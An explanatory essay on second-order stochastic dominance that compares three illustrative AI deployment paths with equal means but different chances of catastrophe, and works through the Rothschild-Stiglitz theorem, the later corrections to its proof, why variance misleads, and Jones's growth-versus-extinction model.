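# Second-Order Stochastic Dominance and the Choice of AI Deployment Paths When Risk Attitudes Are Unknown

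## Risk aversion, outcome distributions and three deployment paths

Second-order stochastic dominance is a rule for comparing two uncertain prospects when the decision-maker's exact attitude to risk is unknown. One prospect dominates another if every risk-averse decision-maker, however cautious, likes it at least as well. Economists developed the rule largely for comparing investments, but it applies to any choice whose outcomes have probabilities and fit on one numerical scale.

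An AI developer can publish a model, open access to it in stages, or keep it for internal use. A deployment path is a policy like these, represented by the probability distribution of outcomes it leads to. Suppose one path has the same expected benefit as another but a higher chance of catastrophe. A regulator or board member might want to rule that path out, but the developer's risk aversion is hard to observe, and its own managers may disagree about it. Can anyone reject the path on behalf of every risk-averse developer, without knowing how risk-averse this one is?

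### Three paths with the same mean

The outcomes of the three example paths below are in units of social benefit, which combine the gains and losses of everyone affected on a single scale. An outcome of 0 leaves society neither better nor worse off, and an outcome of −1000 is the catastrophe. The developer's own earnings are a separate quantity and are not included in these figures.

| Path | −1000 | 0 | 200 | 400 | 600 | Mean |
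|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 49.5% | – | 49.5% | – | 188 |
| B | 2% | 48.5% | – | 44.5% | 5% | 188 |
| C | 2% | – | 92% | 6% | – | 188 |

The numbers are illustrative and describe no real system. All three paths have a mean of 188, which for A is 0.01 × (−1000) + 0.495 × 0 + 0.495 × 400. Both B and C double A's chance of catastrophe, from 1% to 2%. B offsets this with a 5% chance of an unusually good outcome, 600. C offsets it with reliability, delivering a modest 200 in 92% of cases, whereas A gives society no benefit from the release almost half the time.

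We can reject B in favour of A for every risk-averse developer, but we cannot do the same for C. B and C carry the same extra probability of catastrophe, so that figure alone cannot determine whether all risk-averse developers should reject a path.

### Expected utility and risk aversion

The oldest way to value a gamble is by its mean. Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, attributes this approach to Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat, who worked on probability in the 17th century. A, B and C have the same mean, so they are equally good by this standard.

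The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli made the classic objection in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954), the English version of a Latin paper of 1738. He imagines a very poor man who comes by a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket's mean value is 10,000 ducats, but Bernoulli thought the poor man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. The prizes and probabilities are the same for both men, so the ticket's worth to each must depend on something else as well. Bernoulli proposed averaging the utility of the prizes, meaning what each prize is worth to the person who gets it, instead of the prizes themselves.

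Modern expected utility theory keeps that idea. A utility function u assigns a number to each outcome, and the expected utility of a path is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. For path A it is

0.01 × u(−1000) + 0.495 × u(0) + 0.495 × u(400).

The decision-maker chooses the path with the highest total.

Knowing how someone ranks the outcomes is not enough to determine which option they should choose, because the gaps between utilities also matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If getting wet has utility 0, staying dry with the umbrella 5, and walking dry without it 10, then taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 4. If the three utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the order of the outcomes is the same,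 but taking the umbrella has expected utility 4 and leaving it has 4.4. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, since adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, never changes which option has the highest expected utility. Developers may likewise all prefer 400 to 0 and 0 to −1000, but choose different paths because the gaps between their utilities differ.

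A person is risk-averse if their utility function rises with the outcome and is concave, meaning that each further unit adds no more utility than the one before. Bernoulli used the logarithm as his utility function and illustrated its effect with a small gamble. A man with 100 ducats stakes 50 of them on a fair coin, so he will end with either 50 or 150, and the mean is still 100. Winning raises the natural logarithm of his fortune by about 0.41, while losing lowers it by about 0.69, so he is better off not playing. Bernoulli calculated that the gamble is worth less to him than a certain 87 ducats, so taking it is equivalent to losing more than 13. For a man who starts with 200 ducats and stakes the same amount, the equivalent loss is only a little over 6.

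More generally, if u is concave, a sure outcome is at least as good as any gamble with that outcome as its mean. Hart (2011), in *Comparing Risks by Acceptance and Rejection*, writes the condition as u(E[X]) ≥ E[u(X)] for any random variable X, where E stands for the mean. A linear u satisfies this with equality, so a developer with linear utility cares only about the mean and is indifferent between A, B and C. Because this developer is the limiting case of the risk-averse class, "every risk-averse developer prefers A" has to mean "prefers A or is indifferent".

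A concave utility curve can bend gently or sharply. Machina gives the standard measure of the bend, −u″(x)/u′(x), which Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt introduced in the 1960s. Bernoulli's logarithm is undefined for negative numbers, so it cannot handle an outcome of −1000. The function u(x) = −e^(−αx) can, and its bend equals the positive constant α at every x. Suppose a developer faces an even chance of 0 or 400 units of benefit. With α = 0.001, the developer would swap it for a sure benefit of about 180, close to the mean of 200. With α = 0.01, the developer would accept about 67. Both developers are risk-averse, and an outsider who knows only that about a developer does not know α, or even whether the curve belongs to this family.

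### Distribution functions and first-order dominance

Since nobody can observe utility directly, HET Website's *Riskiness*, part of a site on the history of economic thought, starts instead from what the prospects themselves look like. The usual description is the distribution function F, which gives for each level x the probability of an outcome at or below x. For the three paths it takes these values:

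| Level of benefit x | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| from −1000 to just under 0 | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| from 0 to just under 200 | 50.5% | 50.5% | 2% |
| from 200 to just under 400 | 50.5% | 50.5% | 94% |
| from 400 to just under 600 | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| 600 and above | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Low values of the distribution function are good here, because they mean that bad outcomes are unlikely. One path first-order dominates another if its distribution function is nowhere above the other's, which makes it at least as likely as the other to exceed any given level of benefit. Machina describes this as the extension to lotteries of the attitude that more is better: one lottery dominates another if you can build it from the other by shifting probability from lower outcomes to higher ones.

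The choice is easy when a release is simply more careless than A. Such a release might shift one percentage point of probability from 0 to −1000 with no added benefit. Its outcomes would then be −1000 with probability 2%, 0 with probability 48.5% and 400 with probability 49.5%, and the mean would fall to 178. Its distribution function would be 2% instead of 1% from −1000 up to 0, and would match A's everywhere else. A therefore dominates the careless path, and everyone who prefers more benefit to less will reject it, including developers who enjoy risk.

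The proof is short. Think of climbing the scale of benefit from its lowest point. The small step from x to x + dx adds u′(x)dx to utility, and the decision-maker collects it only if the outcome lies above x, which happens with probability 1 − F(x). Expected utility is therefore the utility of the lowest point plus the sum of all these steps, each weighted by the chance of collecting it. Subtract the same expression for a second path with distribution function G, and what remains is

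expected utility of F − expected utility of G = ∫ u′(x) [G(x) − F(x)] dx.

When utility never falls as benefit rises, u′ is never negative, so the integral cannot be negative if G is nowhere below F. In the careless example it equals 0.01 × [u(0) − u(−1000)], which is positive for every increasing u. Conversely, if F lies above G over some stretch of the scale, a utility function that rises on that stretch and is flat elsewhere makes the integral negative, and a person with that function prefers G. First-order dominance is therefore exactly the condition for agreement among all who prefer more to less.

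First-order dominance cannot rank A, B and C, because they have the same mean. Putting u(x) = x into the formula turns the left side into the difference between the two means. If one distribution function lies below another on some stretch and never above it, the means must differ, so the functions of two different paths with the same mean must cross. The table shows that B's function is higher than A's for outcomes below zero but lower between 400 and 600. C's function starts higher than A's, is far lower between 0 and 200, and is higher again between 200 and 400. First-order dominance therefore cannot rule out a path that raises the chance of catastrophe if better outcomes elsewhere keep the mean the same.

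### Agreement among the risk-averse

Ranking paths with equal means requires assuming more about the developer than a preference for more benefit, and the natural assumption to add is that the developer's utility function is concave. One path second-order dominates another if everyone with an increasing, concave utility function finds it at least as good. One can check this from the distributions alone, by comparing the paths' expected shortfalls below every target.

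Three pairs of economists published the ordering in this form in 1969 and 1970: Hadar and Russell (1969) in *Rules for ordering uncertain prospects*, Hanoch and Levy (1969) in *The Efficiency Analysis of Choices Involving Risk*, and Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970) in *Increasing Risk*, which they had presented in earlier versions in 1967 and 1968. Grant and Quiggin (2005) credit the three pairs with reaching the condition independently. HET Website traces the underlying proof to the mathematicians Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya in the 1930s. According to the survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility*, people had used stochastic dominance in various forms since 1932, but it came into wide use only after 1969–70.

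Rothschild and Stiglitz define a risk averter by concavity alone and do not require that utility rise with the outcome. This makes no difference when comparing paths with equal means, because adding a steep enough straight line to a concave function makes it increasing over these outcomes and adds the same amount to the expected utility of every path with mean 188.

The utility functions in a class often disagree about which of two paths is better. A single known utility function assigns one number to each path, so it ranks all paths from best to worst, with ties where the numbers are equal. Levy (1998), in *Stochastic Dominance Decision Rules*, distinguishes full information about preferences, which gives a complete ordering, from partial information, such as knowing only that someone is risk-averse, which gives a partial one. The ordering is partial because one path dominates another only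 if every utility function in the class rates it at least as highly. Widening the class can therefore remove an existing ranking but never create one, which is why first-order dominance, which uses a larger class than the risk-averse functions, ranks fewer pairs than second-order dominance.

The two developers with α = 0.001 and α = 0.01 illustrate a veto. Suppose each can choose between a sure benefit of 100 and the even chance of 0 or 400. The even chance is worth about 180 to the less cautious developer, who takes it, and about 67 to the more cautious one, who prefers the sure 100. Neither is making a mistake, and because they disagree, neither option dominates the other. The pair is unranked rather than tied, since both developers may have strong preferences in opposite directions.

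Hart thinks this is the usual situation. He writes that it "seldom happens" that all decision-makers agree about two gambles, and he calls the resulting order "very partial and far from complete". The order is still transitive, so if every risk-averse developer prefers one path to a second and the second to a third, all of them prefer the first to the third. The order covers only developers who maximise expected utility, and people can be averse to risk in other senses.

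Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that when two distributions have the same mean and their test fails to rank them, there is always one risk averter who prefers the first and another who prefers the second. A failure to rank C against A therefore means that a developer could be risk-averse by the ordinary definition, know about the doubled chance of catastrophe, and still choose C.

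## When every risk-averse developer rejects the fatter tail

Second-order dominance, unlike first-order dominance, can rank two paths whose distribution functions cross. For A to dominate B, A's advantage at low outcomes only has to be large enough to offset everything it gives up at higher outcomes. There are two equivalent ways to measure that advantage.

### Expected shortfall and accumulated area

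Let the target t be any level of benefit. The shortfall is t − X if the outcome X is below t, and zero otherwise. The expected shortfall is its average, E[max(t − X, 0)]. With a target of 0, path A falls short by 1000 in 1% of cases, so its expected shortfall is 10. Path B falls short by 1000 in 2% of cases, so its expected shortfall is 20. Path A second-order dominates path B if A's expected shortfall is no larger than B's at every target.

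| Target t | Expected shortfall of A | Expected shortfall of B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −500 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 200 | 111 | 121 | 10 |
| 400 | 212 | 222 | 10 |
| 500 | 312 | 317 | 5 |
| 600 | 412 | 412 | 0 |

For any target t above 600, both paths always fall short, by t − 188 on average, so the difference in expected shortfall stays at zero. A therefore dominates B. As Abe (2024) notes in *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk*, we only need to compare the two paths at the outcomes that can occur, here −1000, 0, 400 and 600, because each expected shortfall is linear in the target between neighbouring outcomes.

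The second measure is the area under the distribution function from the bottom of the scale up to t. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (2000), in *On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models*, prove that this area equals the expected shortfall. To see why, take an outcome x that has probability p. It raises the distribution function by p at every level from x upward, so by the time one reaches t it has added a rectangle of height p and width t − x. The area of that rectangle, p × (t − x), is also what the outcome adds to the expected shortfall. If F is the distribution function of A and G that of B, the test is therefore

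∫ [G(x) − F(x)] dx ≥ 0, taken from the bottom of the scale up to t, for every t.

Going from A to B moves one percentage point of probability from 0 down to −1000 and five points from 400 up to 600. Between −1000 and 0, B's distribution function is higher than A's by 0.01, which adds up to 10 over 1000 units. The two functions are equal between 0 and 400, so the total stays at 10. Between 400 and 600, B's function is lower by 0.05, which subtracts 10 over 200 units and brings the total back to 0. The total is never negative, so A passes the test.

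### Why the test delivers unanimity

A developer who values every unit of benefit equally up to some level t, and gains nothing from any further unit, has the utility function min(x, t). This function is weakly increasing and concave. Because min(x, t) = t − max(t − x, 0), its expected value is t minus the expected shortfall below t. The table therefore shows that every developer of this kind finds A at least as good as B, whatever their t.

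If A does at least as well as B under every capped function, it does at least as well for every risk-averse developer. Gollier and Kimball (2017), in *New Methods in the Classical Economics of Uncertainty*, call the capped functions a basis for the increasing concave functions, meaning that one can build any increasing concave function by adding capped functions together with non-negative weights. A developer's expected utility is then the same weighted sum of the capped functions' expected values, so it is at least as high under A as under B if each of those expected values is. For first-order dominance, the basis consists of functions that jump from 0 to 1 at a single level.

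The construction is easy to carry out for A and B, since only four outcomes matter. Let s₁ be the average slope of the utility function between −1000 and 0, s₂ its slope between 0 and 400, and s₃ its slope between 400 and 600. At the four outcomes, the utility function equals a constant plus

(s₁ − s₂) min(x, 0) + (s₂ − s₃) min(x, 400) + s₃ min(x, 600).

Concavity means that the slopes never rise from left to right, so the first two weights cannot be negative. The last weight cannot be negative because utility never falls as benefit rises. A's advantage in expected shortfall is 10 at target 0, 10 at target 400 and 0 at target 600, so

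expected utility of A − expected utility of B = 10(s₁ − s₂) + 10(s₂ − s₃) + 0 × s₃ = 10(s₁ − s₃).

The extra percentage point of catastrophe risk lowers B's expected benefit by 0.01 × 1000 = 10 units near the bottom of the scale, where each unit is worth s₁. The 5% chance of an unusually good outcome adds 0.05 × 200 = 10 units near the top, where each unit is worth s₃. A risk-averse developer cannot value units near the top more than units near the bottom, so they never prefer B to A. They are indifferent only if their utility is linear from −1000 to 600, and any curvature in that range makes them strictly prefer A.

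The two developers from the previous section, with utility −e^(−αx), show that risk-averse people can differ widely and still prefer path A to path B. With α = 0.001, A is equivalent to a sure benefit of about 158 and B to one of about 145. With α = 0.01, A is equivalent to a sure loss of about 540 and B to one of about 609, so the second developer would rather release nothing than follow either path.

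Passing the test at every target is also necessary. If A's expected shortfall were larger than B's at even one target t, the developer with utility min(x, t) would prefer B. Passing at every target is therefore necessary and sufficient for all risk-averse developers to find A at least as good as B.

### Spreads and noise

For paths with equal means, Rothschild and Stiglitz connected this test to two other ideas of what makes one prospect riskier than another. The first is a mean-preserving spread, which moves probability outward from the middle of a distribution without changing the mean. In their version, a single spread changes the probabilities of four outcomes. It moves some probability from the second-lowest outcome to the lowest and some from the second-highest to the highest, in amounts whose effects on the mean cancel. The change from A to B is one such spread, with outcomes −1000,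 0, 400 and 600.

The other idea is noise. Suppose one prospect pays X, and another pays X plus a random amount Z that averages zero at every value of X (E[Z | X] = 0). Averaging zero overall is not enough, because a Z that paid out when X was low and cost money when X was high would work as insurance. Rothschild and Stiglitz describe the noisy prospect as a lottery ticket that sometimes pays out another lottery ticket, whose expected value equals the prize it replaces.

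One can turn A into B in this way. Let path A run its course and then, some of the time, gamble with the result:

- If A's outcome is 0, then in about 2% of those cases replace it with a gamble that gives −1000 with probability 3/8 and 600 with probability 5/8. The mean of this gamble is 0.
- If A's outcome is 400, then in about 10% of those cases replace it with a gamble that gives −1000 with probability 1/8 and 600 with probability 7/8. The mean of this gamble is 400.

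The first gamble removes one percentage point of probability from the outcome 0, and the second removes five points from 400. Together they add one point to −1000 and five points to 600, which turns A's distribution into B's. A developer who chooses B over A is in effect choosing A plus two fair gambles that each carry a risk of catastrophe. This equivalence concerns only the probabilities of outcomes, and the actual release need not involve these gambles as a second stage.

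The theorem of Rothschild and Stiglitz is that, for two prospects X and Y with distribution functions F and G, the following statements are equivalent:

1. Y has the same distribution as X plus noise whose mean is zero at every value of X.
2. Everyone with a concave utility function finds X at least as good as Y.
3. The accumulated difference between G and F is never negative, and it is zero at the top of the scale.

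They call the two requirements in the third statement the integral conditions. The requirement at the top of the scale is that the means be equal. *Stochastic Dominance* (2007), a set of Princeton University lecture notes, gives a short derivation. If b is the highest level on the scale, the area under a distribution function up to b equals b minus the mean, so two prospects with equal areas up to b have equal means.

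### The proof

Rothschild and Stiglitz prove the theorem by showing that the first statement implies the second, the second implies the third, and the third implies the first.

The step from noise to preference uses Jensen's inequality, which is the name for the condition u(E[X]) ≥ E[u(X)] from the previous section. Fix one value x of the original prospect. The noise turns x into the gamble x + Z, whose mean is still x. For any concave u, the inequality gives

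E[u(x + Z)] ≤ u(E[x + Z]) = u(x).

This holds at every x, so it also holds on average over the values of X, and E[u(Y)] ≤ E[u(X)]. For A and B, this means that a risk-averse developer would turn down each of the gambles at 0 and 400, or at best be indifferent to it, and so cannot prefer a path that amounts to accepting both.

We can derive the integral conditions from preference by applying the second statement to a few concave functions. Suppose everyone with a concave utility finds X at least as good as Y. With u(x) = x, this means that the mean of X is at least as high as that of Y, and with u(x) = −x, that it is at most as high, so the means are equal. With u(x) = −max(t − x, 0), it means that the expected shortfall of X at target t is no larger than that of Y. Expected shortfall equals accumulated area, so this is the remaining integral condition.

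The hardest part is getting from the integral conditions back to noise. When the number of possible outcomes is finite, G − F is a series of flat steps, some above zero and some below. In their Lemma 1, Rothschild and Stiglitz take the first step above zero and the first step below it, and trim the larger one until both have the same area, which gives one mean-preserving spread. They subtract this spread and repeat the procedure on what is left. Because the number of steps is finite, the procedure ends after a finite number of rounds. A and B need only one round, since the step between −1000 and 0 and the step between 400 and 600 each have an area of 10.

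They then show that adding noise with conditional mean zero can produce any single spread, and that adding several such noise terms in sequence is equivalent to adding one of the same kind. When F and G have infinitely many possible outcomes, they approximate them with distributions that have finitely many and take the limit. Their proof assumes outcomes between 0 and 1, but any bounded range can be rescaled to fit, including the range from −1000 to 600 for A and B.

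### The error in Lemma 1

The theorem is correct, but Lemma 1 is not. Eric Rasmusen found one mistake while teaching the paper around 1990 and worked out a repair with Emmanuel Petrakis. In *Defining the Mean-Preserving Spread*, Rasmusen and Petrakis (1992) point out that the proof assumes a gap between the end of the first step above zero and the start of the first step below it, but the two steps can touch. This happens when an even chance of 0 or 200 replaces a sure benefit of 100. The difference between the distribution functions is +0.5 from 0 to 100 and −0.5 from 100 to 200, so all the probability that moves comes from the single outcome 100. A spread defined on four outcomes must take probability from two different outcomes, so it cannot start from a sure outcome.

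Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997), in *A Comment on Rothschild and Stiglitz's "Increasing Risk"*, found a different mistake. According to Rasmusen (2019), in *The Story of "Defining the Mean-Preserving Spread"*, the problem is that the procedure's intermediate results are not always valid distribution functions. An example that Abe takes from their 1997 paper shows this (outcomes are multiplied by 100). The safer prospect gives 30, 50 or 80 with probability 10% each, and 100 otherwise. The riskier one gives 10, 60 or 90 with probability 10% each, and 100 otherwise. The first step above zero runs from 10 to 30 and has an area of 2, while the first step below zero runs from 50 to 60 and has an area of 1. The procedure therefore cuts the first step off at 20. The resulting function is 10% between 10 and 20 and then drops to zero, so the outcome 20 would need to have a negative probability.

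Rasmusen and Petrakis proposed defining a spread on three outcomes instead of four, so that probability leaves one outcome and moves to both sides of it. They argued that the two definitions are equivalent because two spreads of either kind can make up one of the other. They are right that two three-outcome spreads can make up a four-outcome spread. For example, one can get from A to B by moving 3.5 percentage points from 0 to −1000 and 400, and then 7.5 points from 400 to 0 and 600. The argument fails in the other direction because their construction of a three-outcome spread from two four-outcome spreads may take probability from an outcome that has none in the original distribution.

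Leshno and colleagues also modified the definition and concluded that all the 1970 paper's results still held. As Abe recounts, Deb and Seo (2011), in *Rothschild and Stiglitz's mean preserving*, then gave a counterexample showing that the lemma is false for spreads on four outcomes. It is true for spreads on three outcomes, and with that change the 1970 paper's conditions again imply one another.

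Abe gives a direct construction for the corrected lemma. He starts from the safer prospect and compares the probability of each outcome with its probability under the riskier prospect. He finds the lowest outcome with too little probability, the lowest with too much, and the next one above that with too little. He then moves probability from the middle outcome to the outer two, keeping the mean fixed, until one of the three has the right probability, and repeats the process. For A and B, this takes two rounds, which are the two gambles described earlier. Machina and John Pratt had already published a more general repair in 1997, which Abe also describes. Their spreads can move probability out of a whole interval at once, so they work for continuous distributions as well as finite lists of outcomes.

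None of this affects the ranking of A and B. The change from one to the other is a valid spread under the original definition, and the argument from capped utility functions does not use spreads.

### Paths with different means

The expected-shortfall test works in the same way when the means differ. The equation at the top of the scale becomes an inequality, as one can see by integrating the expected utility formula by parts twice, as Princeton University does. With S for the accumulated area under each path's distribution function and b for the top of the scale, the calculation gives

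expected utility of A − expected utility of B = u′(b) [S_B(b) − S_A(b)] + ∫ (−u″(x)) [S_B(x) − S_A(x)] dx.

The bracket in the first term is the mean of A minus the mean of B. If A has the smaller accumulated area everywhere, both terms are at least zero for every smooth utility function that is increasing and concave. The assumption that more benefit is never worse is necessary only when the means differ, because the first term is zero when they are equal.

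A path cannot dominate another unless its mean is at least as high, as Ogryczak and Ruszczyński note. For a target above every possible outcome, the expected shortfall is the target minus the mean, so the path with the lower mean has the larger shortfall. A small increase in B's best outcome would therefore end A's dominance. If that outcome were 640 instead of 600, B's mean would rise from 188 to 190. The accumulated difference would still reach 10 at benefit 0, but it would fall to zero at 600 and to −2 at 640. A developer who cares only about the mean would then choose B, so the rejection of B would no longer be unanimous. The altered B would not dominate A either, because its expected shortfall at target 0 would still be twice A's.

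If B's best outcome were 560, its mean would be 186 and A would still dominate it. We can get from A to this version of B by first applying the spread that produces the original B and then lowering the top outcome from 600 to 560. Every case of second-order dominance can be split into a spread that preserves the mean and a loss. *Optimal Loss Allocation and Reflected Free Boundaries in Systemic Risk* (2026) proves this for outcomes that are never negative, a condition these paths meet if we add 1000 to every outcome. The proof starts by representing the worse path as the better one plus noise whose conditional mean is zero or less. Adding enough to the noise to bring its conditional mean to zero gives the spread. Subtracting the same amount again gives the loss, which everyone who prefers more to less rejects.

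It can be hard to recognise a dominated path by the noise it adds to another path, because the usual condition requires that noise to average zero or less at every outcome of the original path. Guan, Huang and Wang (2024), in *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance*, prove that a weaker condition is enough. For every level x, the noise need only average zero or less over all the cases in which the original outcome is at or below x. Their result also does not require outcomes to be bounded.

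An extra feature for path A might lose 100 units when A's outcome is 0, gain 80 when it is 400, and make no difference in a catastrophe. The feature always gains when the release goes well, so it fails the usual condition. But its average loss is about 98 units over the cases at or below 0 and about 10 over all cases, so it meets the weaker condition. Every risk-averse developer should leave the feature out, even though it doesn't change the probability of catastrophe.

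### What the comparison of A and B proves

Every risk-averse expected-utility maximiser who has A available, judges outcomes on this benefit scale, and accepts these probabilities will reject B. Beyond placing a catastrophe at −1000, they don't have to decide how much worse it is than an ordinary failure. A board whose members are all risk-averse could therefore reject B without first agreeing on a utility function.

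The condition that A is available matters because dominance compares two paths and does not show that either is worth taking. If the only alternative to B were to release nothing, with a sure benefit of 0, the developer with α = 0.001 would choose B and the developer with α = 0.01 would refuse it. A regulator who used the result to prohibit B would therefore have to show that the developer could follow A or another path that dominates B.

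The outcomes here measure social benefit, so a developer who maximises its own earnings may rank the two releases differently. The ranking depends just as much on the probabilities. Suppose a developer believed that B's chance of catastrophe was 1%, with the other percentage point at 0. B would then differ from A only in having five percentage points of probability at 600 instead of 400. On those beliefs B first-order dominates A, and the developer could choose B without being any less risk-averse than the regulator who objects.

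Path A does better than Path B at every target because B's compensating gains all come from outcomes above 400, where a risk-averse developer values each additional unit least. Path C's compensating gains come in the middle of the scale, so this argument fails for C.

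## Fatter tails that the test cannot rule out

Some risk-averse developers prefer path C to path A, even though C is twice as likely to end in catastrophe. Outcomes are again in units of social benefit.

### Comparing A with C

| Target t | Expected shortfall of A | Expected shortfall of C | C minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −500 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 200 | 111 | 24 | −87 |
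| 400 | 212 | 212 | 0 |

Up to a target of 0, the last column is the same as for B. Above 0 it drops quickly, because C delivers a modest benefit much more reliably than A. It crosses zero at a target of about 21 and reaches −87 at 200. A has the smaller expected shortfall at low targets and C at higher targets, so the pair is unranked.

A path with the same mean and a likelier catastrophe is therefore not necessarily a mean-preserving spread. Two steps turn A into C. The first moves 46 percentage points of probability from 0 and another 46 from 400 to 200, which concentrates probability in the middle. The second is a spread that moves the remaining 3.5 points from 0, sending 1 point to −1000 and 2.5 points to 400. Both steps keep the mean at 188. Risk-averse developers like the first step and dislike the second, and they can disagree about which matters more.

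To see what the disagreement turns on, let s₁ be the average slope of the utility function between −1000 and 0, s₂ its slope between 0 and 200, and s₃ its slope between 200 and 400. Then

expected utility of A − expected utility of C = 10(s₁ − s₂) − 87(s₂ − s₃).

Concavity means neither bracket can be negative, but it does not determine which term is larger. A developer prefers A if the drop in the value of a unit between the loss region and the first 200 units of gain is more than 8.7 times the drop between the first 200 units and the next 200, and prefers C if the ratio is smaller.

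Some developers with utility −e^(−αx) prefer A, and others prefer C. The table gives the sure benefit that each of three such developers would accept in place of A, C, or an even chance of 0 or 400.

| α | Even chance of 0 or 400 | A | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 180 | 158 | 165 | C |
| 0.002 | 161 | 117 | 117 | almost indifferent |
| 0.003 | 143 | 56 | 26 | A |

Within this family, the choice of risk-averse developers changes only once as α rises, from C to A at just under α = 0.002. An outsider who watched these three people take ordinary business risks would have trouble telling them apart, since they value the even chance at 180, 161 and 143. The same modest differences in curvature have a large effect when one of the outcomes is −1000.

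### Why variance misleads

C is twice as likely as A to end in catastrophe, but a regulator who measured risk only by variance, the average squared distance of the outcomes from their mean, would judge C much safer. C's variance is 31,056 and A's is 53,856.

The reason is visible in the expected shortfalls. For two paths with equal means, and with S for the expected shortfall at each target,

variance of C − variance of A = 2 × ∫ [S_C(t) − S_A(t)] dt.

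For targets between −1000 and about 21, C has larger shortfalls than A, and the differences add up to an area of about 5,100. For targets from about 21 to 400, A has the larger shortfalls, and the differences add up to about 16,500. The net area is −11,400, and the difference in variance is twice that, so C's variance is 22,800 lower than A's. Comparing variances lets an advantage at one target cancel a disadvantage at another, which second-order dominance does not allow.

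Rothschild and Stiglitz made this criticism of mean-variance analysis, which was then the usual way of comparing uncertain prospects. If one prospect dominates another with the same mean, it also has the lower variance. For example, A dominates B, and A's variance is 53,856 while B's is 73,856. But a prospect with the lower variance does not always dominate, because some risk-averse people may prefer the one with the higher variance. Rothschild and Stiglitz show that ranking by variance agrees with expected utility only when the utility function is quadratic. A quadratic function has a constant second derivative, so it gives equal weight to the shortfalls at all targets.

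A quadratic utility function cannot represent much fear of catastrophe here. If it keeps rising up to 400, its slope at −1000 is at most 3.5 times its slope at 0. For the developer with α = 0.003, who chooses A, the ratio is about 20. Variance has the advantage of ranking every pair of paths with equal means, and Rothschild and Stiglitz accept it as a sound guide when distributions differ only by a shift and a uniform stretch. That exception does not apply to A and C because they differ in shape.

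### Two conditions that a dominating path must meet

A path can dominate another only if its mean is at least as high, so we can often rule out dominance by comparing means, without computing the whole table.

The other condition is that a dominating path cannot be more likely than the alternative to end in the worst outcome. Let m be the lowest outcome that either path can lead to, and take a target t between m and the next-lowest outcome. Only m falls short of t, so a path's expected shortfall is its probability of m multiplied by t − m. The path more likely to end in m therefore has the larger expected shortfall, which rules out dominance. For continuous distributions, the same argument shows that a dominating path cannot have the higher distribution function on the lowest stretch of the scale where the two functions differ.

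A path with more probability on the worst outcome therefore never dominates one with less, however good its other outcomes are. If it also has the higher mean, the other path cannot dominate it either, so the two are unranked. Suppose a faster version of A raised the good outcome from 400 to 4000 and the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 1.1%, with the extra probability taken from the outcome 0. Its mean would be 1969, more than ten times A's, but the two would still be unranked. The developer in the exponential family with α = 0.005 would still choose A. That developer is cautious but not absurdly so, and would accept a sure 113 instead of an even chance of 0 or 400.

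The condition applies only to the worst outcomes, not to every disaster. Suppose a version of A replaces the 1% chance of −1000 with a 1.9% chance of −500, again taking the extra probability from 0. Disasters become almost twice as likely but half as bad. At every target, the new path's expected shortfall is no larger than A's, and its mean is 188.5, so it dominates A. A regulator who counted only the frequency of disasters would reject it in favor of A, even though every risk-averse developer likes it at least as well.

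### Jones's models of growth and extinction

Faster AI development may well raise both the mean outcome and the chance of the worst one. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction society should accept in return for faster growth. He thinks the two go together because AI that could transform living standards is also the AI most likely to threaten human existence. In his models, benefit is consumption per person, and a planner who adds up everyone's utility makes the choice. The numbers below come from this working paper, not the later journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024).

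In the simpler model, society runs an advanced AI for T years. Consumption grows at rate g while it runs, from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk of extinction. To keep the problem simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and that survivors enjoy the new level of consumption for ever. Extinction has a utility of zero. The planner then chooses T to maximise

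e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

multiplied by a constant for population and discounting that does not affect the choice.

Running the AI a little longer costs a share δ of current utility per year, or δu(c), and adds gcu′(c) through growth. The planner should continue until the two are equal, which happens when

v(c) = u(c) / [c u′(c)] = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates it at about 6 for the United States today, based on a value of $250,000 for a year of life and annual consumption of $40,000 per person.

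How fast v rises as people get richer depends on the curvature of utility. Jones uses u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, and u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1. He chooses ū so that a year of life today is worth 6 years of consumption for every γ. With growth of 10% and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, the planner should stop when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption.

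| γ | Growth in consumption | Years of use | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

With log utility, v(c) = 6 + log c when today's consumption is set to 1. For v(c) to reach 10, log c must rise by 4, so consumption must rise by a factor of about 55. With γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. The log planner accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity because utility keeps rising without limit as consumption grows. With γ above 1, utility has a ceiling, and people soon get close to it.

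If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth 6, so all three planners stop immediately. Jones says he made up both risk figures to show the trade-off, and raising the risk from 1% to 2% cuts the log planner's use from 40 years to none.

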